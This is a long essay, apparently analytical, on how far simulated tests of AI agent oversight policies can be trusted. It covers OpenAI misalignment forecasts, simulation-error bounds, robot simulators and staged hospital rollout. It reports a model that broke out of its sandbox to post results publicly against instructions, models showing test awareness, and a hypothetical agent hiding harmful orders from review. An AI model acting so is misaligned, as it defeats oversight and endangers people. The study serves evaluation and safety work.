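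Nobody has fairly scored the GPT-5.5 forecasts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed its simulation so much by July that the real rates were no longer comparable with the April forecasts. The harassment forecast fell from about 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI expected the two models to produce about the same amount of disallowed content on average, so much of the drop probably comes from a change in how it measured harassment. The company says it will prioritize scoring future forecasts.

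OpenAI checked the newer simulation by having GPT-5.5 reply to its own past conversations. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The check tests the simulated setting, but not whether a forecast for a new model comes true.

One forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched real use. OpenAI simulated its own staff using the model as a coding agent and predicted that severe misbehaviour would be more common than with GPT-5.5. Severe misbehaviour here means actions a user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of the model, it saw "increases of similar magnitude".

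The next forecast, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), was in the opposite direction. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 severe flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. That makes the result more credible, though it doesn't rule out suspicions that the models never wrote down.

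### A failure that the tests missed

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, January 2026) argued that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from later that year. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't caught. In one task, it was told to post results only on Slack. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website.

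OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish and can stop a session until the user has looked at it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. After several weeks of renewed access, the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

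This is closer to a test of a deployment policy than the forecasts are, because it changed the rules around the model and was followed by real use. But it is much weaker as a prediction, because OpenAI chose situations it already knew about and didn't forecast how often the monitor would miss something. OpenAI had also retrained the model, so the good results in the weeks that followed can't be credited to the monitor alone.

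### Forecasting at the hospital

The hospital can't use OpenAI's method before its first deployment, but it could when the vendor replaces the agent's model on day 60. By then it would have about 18,000 dictated orders. It could run the new model on the same dictations without filing anything, and pharmacists could check the results against the orders the hospital finally used. If the new model makes a harmful error once in 1,000 orders, the hospital should find about 18 errors, and could then estimate the rate at between roughly 0.6 and 1.6 per 1,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the hospital would have about a 17% chance of finding none.

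The hospital still couldn't learn from these logs how its pharmacists would behave under a rule it hadn't tried. It could use them to forecast the new model's errors, then score the forecast after another 60 days. To keep the comparison fair, it would have to write down the forecast before the switch and count harmful errors the same way throughout. If it improved its definition of a harmful error on day 90, it would have to apply the new definition to the old orders too, or nobody could check the forecast.

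## Which conclusions survive when the generator is wrong?

OpenAI's simulation often predicted correctly whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, even when its forecast of the rate was far off. The hospital's generator is based on much less data, so its rates are probably less accurate. Some of its conclusions could still be right, because different conclusions require the generator to be accurate in different ways.

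| Conclusion | What the generator has to get right |
|---|---|
| A failure is possible | One chain of events that could really happen |
| One policy is safer than another | Which policy breaks the limit more often |
| A policy meets a limit | The violation probability, to within the policy's margin below the limit |
| A failure has a given frequency | The probability itself |
| No serious failure exists | Every way the system could fail |

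### How errors add up over a rollout

If real and simulated rollouts are a total variation distance d apart, the simulated violation probability is wrong by at most d. The error in the tail loss, the average loss over the worst 5% of rollouts, has no such bound. Suppose the real system has a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000 that the generator never produces. In Duffey's two-policy example, this would raise the bold policy's violation probability by less than one percentage point but raise its tail loss from 47 to about 239.

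It is hard to judge the distance between whole rollouts, and easier to ask how accurate each step is. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn which actions to take by trial and error), connects the two. Suppose that in every state, the generator's probabilities for what happens next are within a distance δ of the real ones. The real and simulated processes then share at least 1 − δ of their probability after one step, and at least (1 − δ)ᴴ after H steps. Therefore

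d ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ ≤ H × δ

With δ = 0.01, the estimated violation probability could be wrong by up to 18 percentage points after 20 steps and 87 after 200. If each of the hospital's 9,000 monthly orders is a step, δ has to be about one in a million to guarantee that the monthly estimate is within one percentage point of the true value.

A total, such as utility summed over a rollout, can go wrong faster because an early error affects every later step. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and the generator scores the steps correctly, the older form of the lemma limits the error in the expected total to δ × H × (H − 1) / 2. For 300 steps and δ = 0.01, that is about 449, which is useless because the total can't exceed 300. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, used the shared-probability argument above to get a better limit:

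error in expected total ≤ H − (1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ) / δ

This gives 205. They also proved that no smaller limit is possible, using a system that stays in a good state forever and a model of it that enters a permanent bad state with probability δ at each step.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the error grows with the square of the horizon, and that some researchers therefore keep rollouts in learned models to fewer than ten steps. In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) describes the growth as linear. The two results agree because Jiang measures the error relative to the largest possible total reward, which also grows with the horizon.

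Jiang's version of the lemma averages the error over the situations the policy meets in the real system. A generator's good record under full review therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate under the high-risk list, where pharmacists read far fewer orders.

### When a ranking is guaranteed

Suppose policy A breaks the limit more often than policy B in the simulation. The real gap between them can be smaller than the simulated one, but only by as much as the two errors combined:

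real gap ≥ simulated gap − error for A − error for B

The policy that looks safer in simulation is certain to be safer if the simulated gap is larger than the sum of the errors in the two estimates. In the two-policy example, the bold policy breaks the limit in 7.8% of rollouts and the cautious policy in 2.0%, a gap of 5.8 points. If the generator is equally accurate for both, each figure has to be within 2.9 points of the truth. Guaranteeing that over 20 steps requires each step to be accurate to within about 0.0014. The true chance of entering the adverse state, assumed to be 2%, would have to be between about 1.86% and 2.14%, and nobody could know it that precisely before deployment.

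This guarantee covers every error, including errors that shift the two policies' results in opposite directions. Often, though, an error shifts both in the same direction. If the real chance is 4% a step, the bold policy's violation probability is 7.3 points higher than the simulation predicted, and the cautious policy's is 2 points higher. These errors add up to 9.3 points, well over the gap, but the bold policy is still less safe.

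### What changes when one number changes

Let p be the chance of entering the adverse state at each step. The bold policy breaks the limit if this happens in the first four steps, and the cautious policy only if it happens in the first. Their violation probabilities are therefore

bold: 1 − (1 − p)⁴

cautious: p

The table shows the results for several values of p, with a ceiling of 5% on the violation probability.

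| p | Bold: violations | Cautious: violations | Passes the 5% ceiling | Bold policy's lead in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.0% | 0.5% | Both | +2.84 |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 1.0% | Both | +1.78 |
| 0.02 | 7.8% | 2.0% | Cautious only | −0.07 |
| 0.04 | 15.1% | 4.0% | Cautious only | −2.90 |
| 0.08 | 28.4% | 8.0% | Neither | −6.25 |

The bold policy breaks the limit more often for every p between 0 and 1, so a tester can be wrong about p and still be right about which policy is safer. Whether each policy passes does depend on p. Both pass when p is below about 0.0127, only the cautious policy passes from there to about 0.05, and neither passes above that.

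The ranking of policies by expected utility is the most fragile conclusion. The bold policy earns 0.2 more in each normal step but loses 10 on entering the adverse state, so it has the higher expected utility only if there are more than 50 normal steps per entry on average. If p is the chance of entering the adverse state at each normal step, that average is (1 − p) / p, which equals 50 when p is 1/51, or about 0.0196. Duffey assumed a value just above this, 0.02. A tester who assumed 0.019 would have ranked the bold policy higher.

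In this example, raising p from 0.02 to 0.03 cuts the bold policy's expected utility from 8.8 to 2.6, but its tail loss rises only from 47.4 to 48.7, because no rollout can lose more than 50. Duffey writes that a modest increase in how often adverse conditions occur can have the opposite effect, raising tail risk disproportionately while leaving expected utility largely unchanged.

The safety ranking survives any change in p, but it depends on a structural feature of the generator: the bold policy loses 10 on entering the adverse state. Without that loss, the bold policy's total falls to −40 only when all 20 steps are adverse, as the cautious policy's does. Both policies then break the limit with probability p, so they are equally safe at every value of p. Varying p alone would not have revealed this dependence.

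The example also assumes that both policies are equally likely to enter the adverse state. If caution made that state more likely, perhaps because delays led to a backlog, the cautious policy could be less safe than the bold one. It would be less safe if its chance of entering the state were above 7.8% per step while the bold policy's chance stayed at 2%.

### Reporting the break-even value

A break-even value is the value of an assumption at which the conclusion changes. In the two-policy example, the break-even value for the one-off loss is 3.2, because the bold policy breaks the limit more often than the other policy if the loss is at least 3.2, and equally often if it is smaller. Reporting the break-even value is more useful than reporting that the bold policy is less safe when the loss is 10, because someone who doubts the 10 can ask whether the real loss could be under 3.2.

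Suppose the generator's hospital pharmacists catch half of the harmful errors when reviewing 300 orders a day. The high-risk list then catches 72% of harmful errors, and full review catches 50%. The table shows how much each assumption would have to change, with the others fixed, for the two rules to tie.

| Assumption | Value in the generator | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful errors that involve listed drugs | 80% | 56% |
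| Share caught at 20 orders a day | 90% | 62.5% |
| Share caught at 300 orders a day | 50% | 72% |
| Number of harmful errors under the list, relative to full review | 1 | 1.8 |
| Agent's error rate, if equal under both rules | 1 in 1,000 | None |

The staff can now ask whether any of these values is realistic. A pharmacist may not know what share of errors the team catches at 300 orders a day, but may be confident that it is under 72%.

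Break-even values for single assumptions can make a conclusion look safer than it is, because several assumptions may be wrong at once. Suppose 70% of harmful errors involve listed drugs, and pharmacists catch 80% of the harmful errors in the orders they review at 20 orders a day, but 57% at 300. Each figure is well short of the break-even value that would reverse the result by itself. Together they reverse it, because reviewing only listed drugs catches 0.7 × 80%, or 56%, of all harmful errors, and reviewing every order catches 57%. The hospital should also look for the smallest combined change that reverses the result.

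### Do rankings survive in practice?

Much of the evidence comes from robotics, where researchers can run the same program in a simulator and on a real machine. Roboticists call this program a policy, but it corresponds to the AI agent in the hospital, not the hospital's approval rules.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested eight versions of a Google DeepMind robot controller in a simulator that generates video of what the robot's cameras would see. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly too high on three of four tasks, but simulated and real performance still rose and fell together. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*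 (2025), paired comparisons ranked controllers in the same order in a physics simulator as on real robots.

However, rankings don't always survive. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five controllers in three simulators and on real robots. It measures agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated. The three simulators averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. One of them, VLA-Arena, matched the real order perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but scored 0 when they changed the lighting and image quality. There, the controller it ranked second came last on real robots, and the one it ranked fourth came first. These correlations are imprecise because only five controllers were compared. A random order would score 0.7 or more in a single test about 12% of the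 time.

Ranking mistakes matter less when the controllers are almost equally good, so the study also measured the real difference in success rate between controllers that a simulator put in the wrong order. It took the largest such difference for each of the five controllers and averaged them. The average was 3 percentage points for REALM, the best of the three simulators, and 13 for SIMPLER, the worst. REALM's mistakes were thus mostly between controllers with similar success rates, where the error bound offers the least protection.

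These studies may disagree partly because one compared more similar controllers than the other. Choromanski and colleagues compared versions of one controller, which probably react to a simulator's flaws in similar ways. The other study compared controllers from different developers. One may cope well with unrealistic lighting and another badly, so their errors don't cancel when the two are compared. Comparisons were also error-prone with the public WildChat conversations, where forecasts of which of two models would misbehave less were right only 63.9% of the time.

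One way to check for shared errors is to test whether the same changes lower performance in simulation and in reality. Unfamiliar objects lowered real robots' performance the most. REALM reproduced this result, but in VLA-Arena, moving objects around lowered performance far more than replacing them. The hospital could similarly check whether its real and simulated pharmacists miss the same kinds of planted error.

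The hospital shouldn't count on its generator's errors cancelling when it compares its two rules. The rules differ mainly in how many orders a pharmacist reads, and the generator is least reliable about the effect of workload.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A small number of real trials can correct a simulator's bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some cases both in the simulator and in reality, and many more in the simulator alone. A simple version of their estimate is

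estimate = average simulated score on the extra cases + average of (real score − simulated score) on the paired cases

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists catch 45 of 50 planted errors, or 90%, and its simulated pharmacists catch 48 of the same 50, or 96%. The simulated pharmacists catch 94% of another 2,000 errors. Subtracting the 6-point gap between the two groups gives a corrected estimate of 88% for the real pharmacists. This estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased, as long as the paired and extra errors are random draws from the errors the hospital wants to know about.

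The method saves real trials only if the simulator predicts individual results well. The difference between each real score and its paired simulated score must vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores are equally variable, this simple version needs a correlation above 0.5 between them. A simulated pharmacist who catches the same share of errors as a real one, but not the same errors, would not reduce the number of real trials needed.

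Badithela and colleagues tested the method on pick-and-place robots. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for one controller's average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Real trials alone would have needed over 25% more objects to reach the same precision than the savings calculation assumed for the combined method. For a second controller, the saving was over 20%. The correlations for the two controllers were 0.72 and 0.59. In a third test, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit.

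Even in the best case, the simulator replaced only about a quarter of the real trials. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 60 pairs, so running more simulations doesn't remove it. For the second controller, the interval stopped shrinking well before the researchers had drawn all 50,000 simulated results. Their guarantee also assumes that the paired and extra objects come from the same population. This held only approximately, because the paired objects were mostly toy kitchen items and the extra ones came from a library of 3D models.

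### Planning for the worst generator in a set

Without real trials, a tester can choose a set of generators and judge each policy by its worst result in the set. Researchers study this approach as robust Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. In the robust version, those probabilities can take any values in an uncertainty set, and the best policy is the one with the highest worst-case return.

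Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a set built from data gives a probabilistic guarantee. For example, if the set has a 95% chance of containing the truth, the chosen policy has at least a 95% chance of doing as well as its worst-case figure or better. The hospital has no data on its agent, so it can't attach a probability to its set. It can only claim that the figure holds if the set contains the truth.

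Choosing the policy with the better worst case can lower expected utility. Suppose p in the two-policy example could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05. The cautious policy has the better worst case, with an expected utility of −3.4 compared with −7.4 for the bold policy. But if p is really 0.01, the cautious policy's expected utility is 1.8 lower than the bold policy's.

Planning for the worst case in a set of possible models leads to unnecessary caution if the set includes combinations that can't happen. Suppose a hospital knows that its pharmacists catch 80% of errors overall, with equal numbers of errors by day and by night, but that the rate on either shift could be as low as 70%. If one shift catches 70%, the other must catch 90%, so 20% of errors get through in every case. A set that lets the two rates vary separately allows both to be 70%, so in its worst case 30% of errors get through.

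Rectangular sets, in which each state varies separately, are popular because they make the calculation manageable. Grand-Clément shows that with other sets, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be computationally intractable. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compares a rectangular set with one in which shared factors drive the uncertainty. In three tests, the same policy's worst-case score was 9 to 12% lower with the rectangular set. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that the usual way of building sets from data, as confidence regions, is also too cautious. They use prior knowledge to choose smaller sets that give the same guarantee.

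A policy that learns can have a better worst case than any fixed one. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the planner doesn't know which is which. The best fixed policy picks at random every time and gets half of the possible reward. A policy that picks at random once, sees the result and then repeats whichever action works loses only part of the first reward. If each round's reward counts for 81% as much as the one before, that policy gets about 90% of the possible total. The advantage depends on seeing the result quickly, but the hospital may not discover a harmful order for weeks.

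### Policies that exploit the simulator

The error bounds above hold for every policy, including one chosen because it scores best in the generator. But that policy may not be the best one in reality. Lobel and Parr show that the real loss from choosing it can be as large as two errors combined:

loss from choosing the wrong policy ≤ error for the truly best policy + error for the chosen policy

The generator may underestimate how good the best policy is and overestimate the policy it ranks first. Overestimating the top-ranked policy is especially likely when there are many candidates. Suppose the hospital tries 20 versions of its rule, all with a true violation probability of 10%, and the generator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the version that looks safest will appear to have a violation probability of about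 4.4%.

An automated search can also find a policy that exploits a specific flaw in the simulator. Suppose the hospital's programmer made simulated pharmacists catch 90% of errors up to 100 orders a day and 50% above that. The search would settle on a rule that sends exactly 100. If real pharmacists' catch rate instead falls steadily from 90% at 20 orders to 50% at 300, they would catch about 79% of errors at 100 orders, compared with the simulated 90%. Learned simulators can have stranger flaws. Jiang cites research in which models trained on raw images produced situations that the real system could never reach.

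In *A Practical Recipe*, briefly training the robot controllers on data from REALM raised the average rank correlation with real results from 0.70 to 0.875, probably because the simulator no longer penalised controllers that were merely unused to its graphics. But according to the paper, too much training lets a controller memorise particular movements, which hides how badly it copes with new conditions. The hospital can guard against a similar problem by tuning its rule on one generator and scoring it on another written by someone else, though this won't catch a flaw that both generators share.

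### When people and models respond to the policy

Most generators simulate people and models as behaving the same way under every policy. When real people and models adapt to the policy, the generator's errors differ between policies and no longer cancel when the policies are compared.

Suppose the vendor uses the pharmacists' corrections to improve the agent, and this halves its harmful errors on the drugs they review. Out of 100 harmful errors, the list originally let through 28 and full review let through 50. With the improved agent, the list leaves 40 errors on listed drugs, of which pharmacists miss 4, and 20 on unlisted drugs, all of which get through, for a total of 24. Full review leaves 50 errors, of which pharmacists miss 25. The list's advantage shrinks from 22 errors to 1 because full review produces corrections for every drug, so the agent improves on the unlisted drugs too.

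A model that deliberately evaded review would be a harder problem. If it could tell which orders pharmacists read, it could confine harmful orders to unlisted drugs, and the list would catch none of them. Randomly checking one in ten unlisted orders as well would catch about 9% of the harmful ones. The generator's assumption that 80% of harmful errors involve listed drugs would then be wrong, even if it had been accurate before the hospital adopted the list.

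Worst-case sets offer some protection against adaptation. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner picks the policy first, and an imagined adversary then picks the worst behaviour in the set. The guarantee holds even if people respond to the policy, as long as their new behaviour stays in the set. If they keep changing over time, the set has to allow for that too. The hospital still has to anticipate these responses to include them in the set.

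### Failures that a simulation finds, and failures it doesn't

A wrong generator can still find real failures. Choromanski and colleagues used theirs to look for unsafe behaviour in edited scenes. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the lid. The researchers then set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same things. The simulator's success rates were too low, but it could still show that these failures were possible.

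The real test was still necessary because the same simulator sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, and a failure that depends on such an object is only a flaw in the simulation. The hospital should likewise try to reproduce a simulated failure in a practice system, or at least confirm that each step leading to it could happen in its pharmacy.

Finding no failures is much weaker evidence. The calculation that gave the hospital's earlier figure of 30,000 orders, known as the rule of three, applies to rollouts too. If n independent rollouts produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the generator's failure probability is below about 3/n. For the real system, the distance between the generator and reality has to be added:

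real failure probability < 3/n + d

With d = 0.02, 3,000 clean rollouts give an upper limit of 2.1%, and three million lower it only to 2.0001%. Beyond a few thousand rollouts, nearly all of the remaining doubt is about the generator. No number of clean rollouts can bring the limit to zero, so simulation can't rule out a serious failure.

Real orders don't have the extra d, but they accumulate slowly. When pharmacists catch nine in ten errors, full review meets the hospital's 10% limit only if the agent makes a harmful error less than about once in 8,500 orders. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 25,600 orders without a harmful error, or 85 days. An agent with a true rate of one in 10,000 is good enough, but it has a 92% chance of making at least one harmful error in that time and failing the test. The hospital would then need roughly a million orders, or about nine years, to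 distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 8,500.

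## How should a simulated test enter the decision to deploy?

An organisation that can't validate its generator before deployment still has to decide how much its decision to deploy can rely on the simulation. Banks and medical device makers routinely make this kind of judgment about models. In both fields, a model needs stronger evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm.

### How device makers and banks decide

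The main standard for medical device models is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' V&V 40, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). It covers physics-based models, and the US Food and Drug Administration built its own guidance on it. In the procedure, as Pathmanathan explains it, the developer states a specific question about the real world, such as whether an implant will resist fatigue under the worst expected load, and describes how the model will help answer it.

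The developer then rates the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. Influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, such as laboratory or clinical tests. The two ratings together give the model risk, and a higher risk calls for more rigorous checks. V&V 40 grades those checks on 23 factors, according to Pathmanathan and colleagues. For example, a developer might compare the model with one physical sample, several, or a statistically meaningful number.

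In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) applied the standard to one model with two uses. In the first, the model was the only evidence that adding screw holes wouldn't weaken a metal plate for broken ribs. In the second, it supplemented physical tests of plates in new shapes. They rated the consequence as medium for both uses, but the model's influence as high for the first and medium for the second. They ran the same checks for both, at the level the riskier use required, but set the acceptable error separately for each, at 10% for the second.

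The model's results were within 5% of those from physical bending tests, and it predicted that extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%. Because that change is much smaller than the model's error, the conclusion depends on the error being almost the same with and without the extra holes. Park and Lee didn't test plates with extra holes, and they acknowledge that doing so would add evidence. The standard also leaves a lot to judgment. Even for the riskier use, they checked the model under only one test condition, which is the lowest grade for that factor.

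By this standard, the hospital would need very strong evidence for its generator if it were the only basis for choosing a rule, because a wrong dose can kill. Pathmanathan says the consequence rating should reflect how likely the harm is as well as how severe. But the hospital can't use its simulated error rate to argue that harm is unlikely, because that rate is a guess. It can instead reduce the generator's influence by planning from the start to base the decision partly on real observations.

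On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7, the banking guidance that one of Dixon's six delegation policies imitates (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, how thoroughly a model should be checked depends on what a bank uses it for and how much business relies on it. For a model that matters little, a bank may only need to keep a record of it and monitor its performance. If a model matters more, independent experts with enough standing to get it changed should criticise its assumptions, and the bank should compare its outputs with real outcomes.

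A bank normally validates a model before using it. If an urgent need prevents this, the guidance suggests explaining the model's limitations to the people concerned, and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Although this exception is for urgent needs, it is the part of the guidance that best fits the hospital, which can't fully validate its generator before deployment however long it waits.

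The guidance isn't binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems. OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that this framework sets no requirements for banks either. Neither the bank texts nor the FDA guidance sets a general pass mark for a model's accuracy.

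### Choosing an oversight rule and then testing it

*READY or Not*, published by researchers at the company Scale AI and two universities, does set a pass mark, though for the agent and its human reviewers together. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the agent on representative cases and score the results.
2. Use some of the cases to find the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target and any limit on risk.
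3. Freeze that policy and test it on the remaining cases. It qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

An organisation whose policy fails can't adjust it and try again on the same cases.

In the worked example, 16 AI systems answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also said how confident it was. The policy accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician, so

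reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of review

The researchers chose each system's threshold on 375 cases and tested it on the other 375. The target was 76%. The table shows four of the systems.

| System | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed | Reliability | Lower bound | Lowest review success rate that would qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
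| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. About 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's, so it reached higher reliability with less review. GLM-5.2 needed the least review but failed, and so few of its answers went to a clinician that even perfect reviewers wouldn't have changed that. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only because a clinician would review every answer.

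The researchers had aimed for 81% on the first half of the cases, which included a five-point margin to allow for luck in the choice of threshold. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies qualified with this margin and only 46% without it.

The researchers assumed that clinician review succeeds 90% of the time, but no clinician reviewed any answers in this example. The last column of the table shows how far that rate could fall before each system failed. The researchers used the same rate whether clinicians reviewed a tenth of the answers or all of them. The hospital couldn't assume a constant rate, because its choice depends on how workload affects review.

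The method also makes the strong assumption that the test cases are representative, meaning that they are drawn independently from the same population of cases the agent will meet in use. Old records may not be representative if patients, record-keeping or the questions people ask have since changed. Several cases from one patient aren't independent, so the researchers would analyse them as a group. And 375 cases are too few to learn much from about rare failures. Even if none contained a harmful error, the upper limit under the rule of three would be 0.8%, or 72 harmful errors in the hospital's 9,000 monthly orders.

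The example is also easier to test than many deployments because review happens after the agent has finished, so the researchers could try every threshold on the same saved answers. If a person steps in partway through, the agent's later actions change, and an organisation has to run or simulate each policy separately. If it simulates them, holding back some rollouts for the final test doesn't protect against errors in the generator, because the same generator produced the held-back rollouts and the others.

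### Moving from simulation to patients

Staged release provides the evidence that a generator can't. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists "validated deployment" as one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. It also calls for studying AI's effects on mental health through real-world trials, rolled out cautiously and in stages as clinical trials are. Nubank followed a short version of this sequence, moving from simulated customers to real ones.

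The hospital could use five stages:

| Stage | What is real | What the hospital can learn | What it still can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Order volumes | Which assumptions decide between the rules | Whether those assumptions are true |
| Practice queue | Pharmacists and their workload | How many planted errors they catch | How often the agent errs |
| Silent trial | Doctors' dictation and the agent's drafts, which nobody files | The agent's error rate | How people behave once they rely on the agent |
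| One ward | Everything, at 30 orders a day | Whether unexpected problems appear | How pharmacists cope with 300 orders a day |
| Whole hospital | Everything | How the chosen rule performs | How the other rule would have performed |

The simulation comes first because it takes few resources and can save effort later. It can eliminate a rule that fails even under favourable assumptions, such as a pharmacist who never tires. It can also show the staff what to measure first, which in this case is the share of errors pharmacists catch at 300 orders a day.

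The silent trial could quickly settle the disagreement behind the hospital's 59% and 9%. Staff would enter orders as they do now, while the agent drafted the same orders for comparison. Ten days would produce 3,000 drafts. If the agent makes a harmful error once in 1,000 orders, the hospital should find about three and has a 5% chance of finding none. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance of finding none is 74%.

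Starting on one ward limits the damage if the hospital has misjudged something. Suppose the agent makes a harmful error once in 1,000 orders, and the ward's pharmacist reviews every order and catches nine errors in ten. Over 30 days and 900 orders, the chance that at least one harmful order reaches a patient is about 9%, compared with 59% for the whole hospital. The risk per order is the same, but the ward has far fewer orders. The ward would meet the hospital's 10% limit even at the higher of the two error rates.

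The hospital also needs a rule for stopping the trial. Suppose a second pharmacist rereads the ward's orders every evening and finds all the agent's harmful errors, including those the first pharmacist caught. The hospital could pause the agent at the fourth harmful error. The table gives the probability of a pause within 30 days, assuming errors are independent.

| Agent's harmful error rate | Chance of a pause |
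|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 29% |
| 1 in 100 | 98% |

This trigger rarely stops an agent that performs as expected and almost always stops one that is ten times worse. But it would usually miss an agent that is three times worse, so a month without a pause doesn't prove that the agent is as good as the hospital assumed. Errors can also reach patients before the trigger stops the agent. If the rate is one in 100, the fourth error comes after about 13 days on average, and by then there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one of the four has reached a patient.

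After each stage, the staff should update the generator with what they have seen. Sometimes that means changing a number, but if the errors come from a cause the generator doesn't contain, such as two drugs with similar names, they have to add it and rerun the comparison. They also have to recalculate the trigger, which could otherwise fire far too rarely, like the rule based on doctors' complaints.

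A successful month on one ward could still mislead the hospital. A pharmacist with 30 orders a day has plenty of time to read them, so full review would look good on that ward even if it failed at 300 orders a day. The hospital therefore needs the result from the practice queue before it expands, and it should expand in steps, perhaps to 100 orders a day before 300.

### Will people read the result as a forecast?

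A critic could object that people will treat any number from a simulation as a forecast, whatever caveats come with it. *READY or Not* provides some support for this. Its own rule is to state an assumed success rate for review, but its abstract reports the 29.6% and 39.2% review rates without mentioning the assumed 90%. If the paper's own abstract can omit the assumption, a hospital board that sees one slide is unlikely to remember it.

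The usual reply is that deciding without a simulation also depends on assumptions. A hospital that has pharmacists review every order because this seems safest is assuming that they will stay careful at 300 orders a day. Without a model, the hospital doesn't have to state that assumption, and nobody can check it.

The reply is right about the assumptions, but it doesn't show that the hospital needs to publish a violation probability. The staff can tell the board that the list is better unless pharmacists catch more than 72% of harmful errors at full workload. That gives the board something to check and is hard to mistake for a forecast. If the board insists on a probability, the staff should state the assumed error rate in the same sentence.

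The hospital could also have skipped the simulation and started with a small live trial. That is reasonable when mistakes appear quickly and are easy to reverse. But here, a trial on one ward would probably have made full review look safe, and the staff would have had less reason to test their pharmacists at 300 orders a day.

### What to disclose

The FDA recommends a self-contained report on a model's credibility, according to Pathmanathan, and *READY or Not* keeps measured results separate from assumptions so that readers can replace an assumption they doubt. The hospital could put the essentials on one page:

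| What to disclose | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide what to measure before the ward trial, not to estimate harm |
| Main assumptions | 80% of harmful errors involve listed drugs. Pharmacists catch 90% of errors at 20 orders a day and 50% at 300. The agent errs equally often under both rules |
| Who wrote the generator | A supporter of the list, with a second version by a pharmacist who distrusts it |
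| What they checked it against | Pharmacy records, for order volumes only |
| Sweep | Agent's error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and catch rate at 300 orders a day from 40% to 90%. Doctors dictated equally carefully in every run |
| Break-even value | The rules tie if pharmacists catch 72% of errors at 300 orders a day |
| What would overturn the choice | Pharmacists catch more than 80 of 100 planted errors at 300 orders a day |

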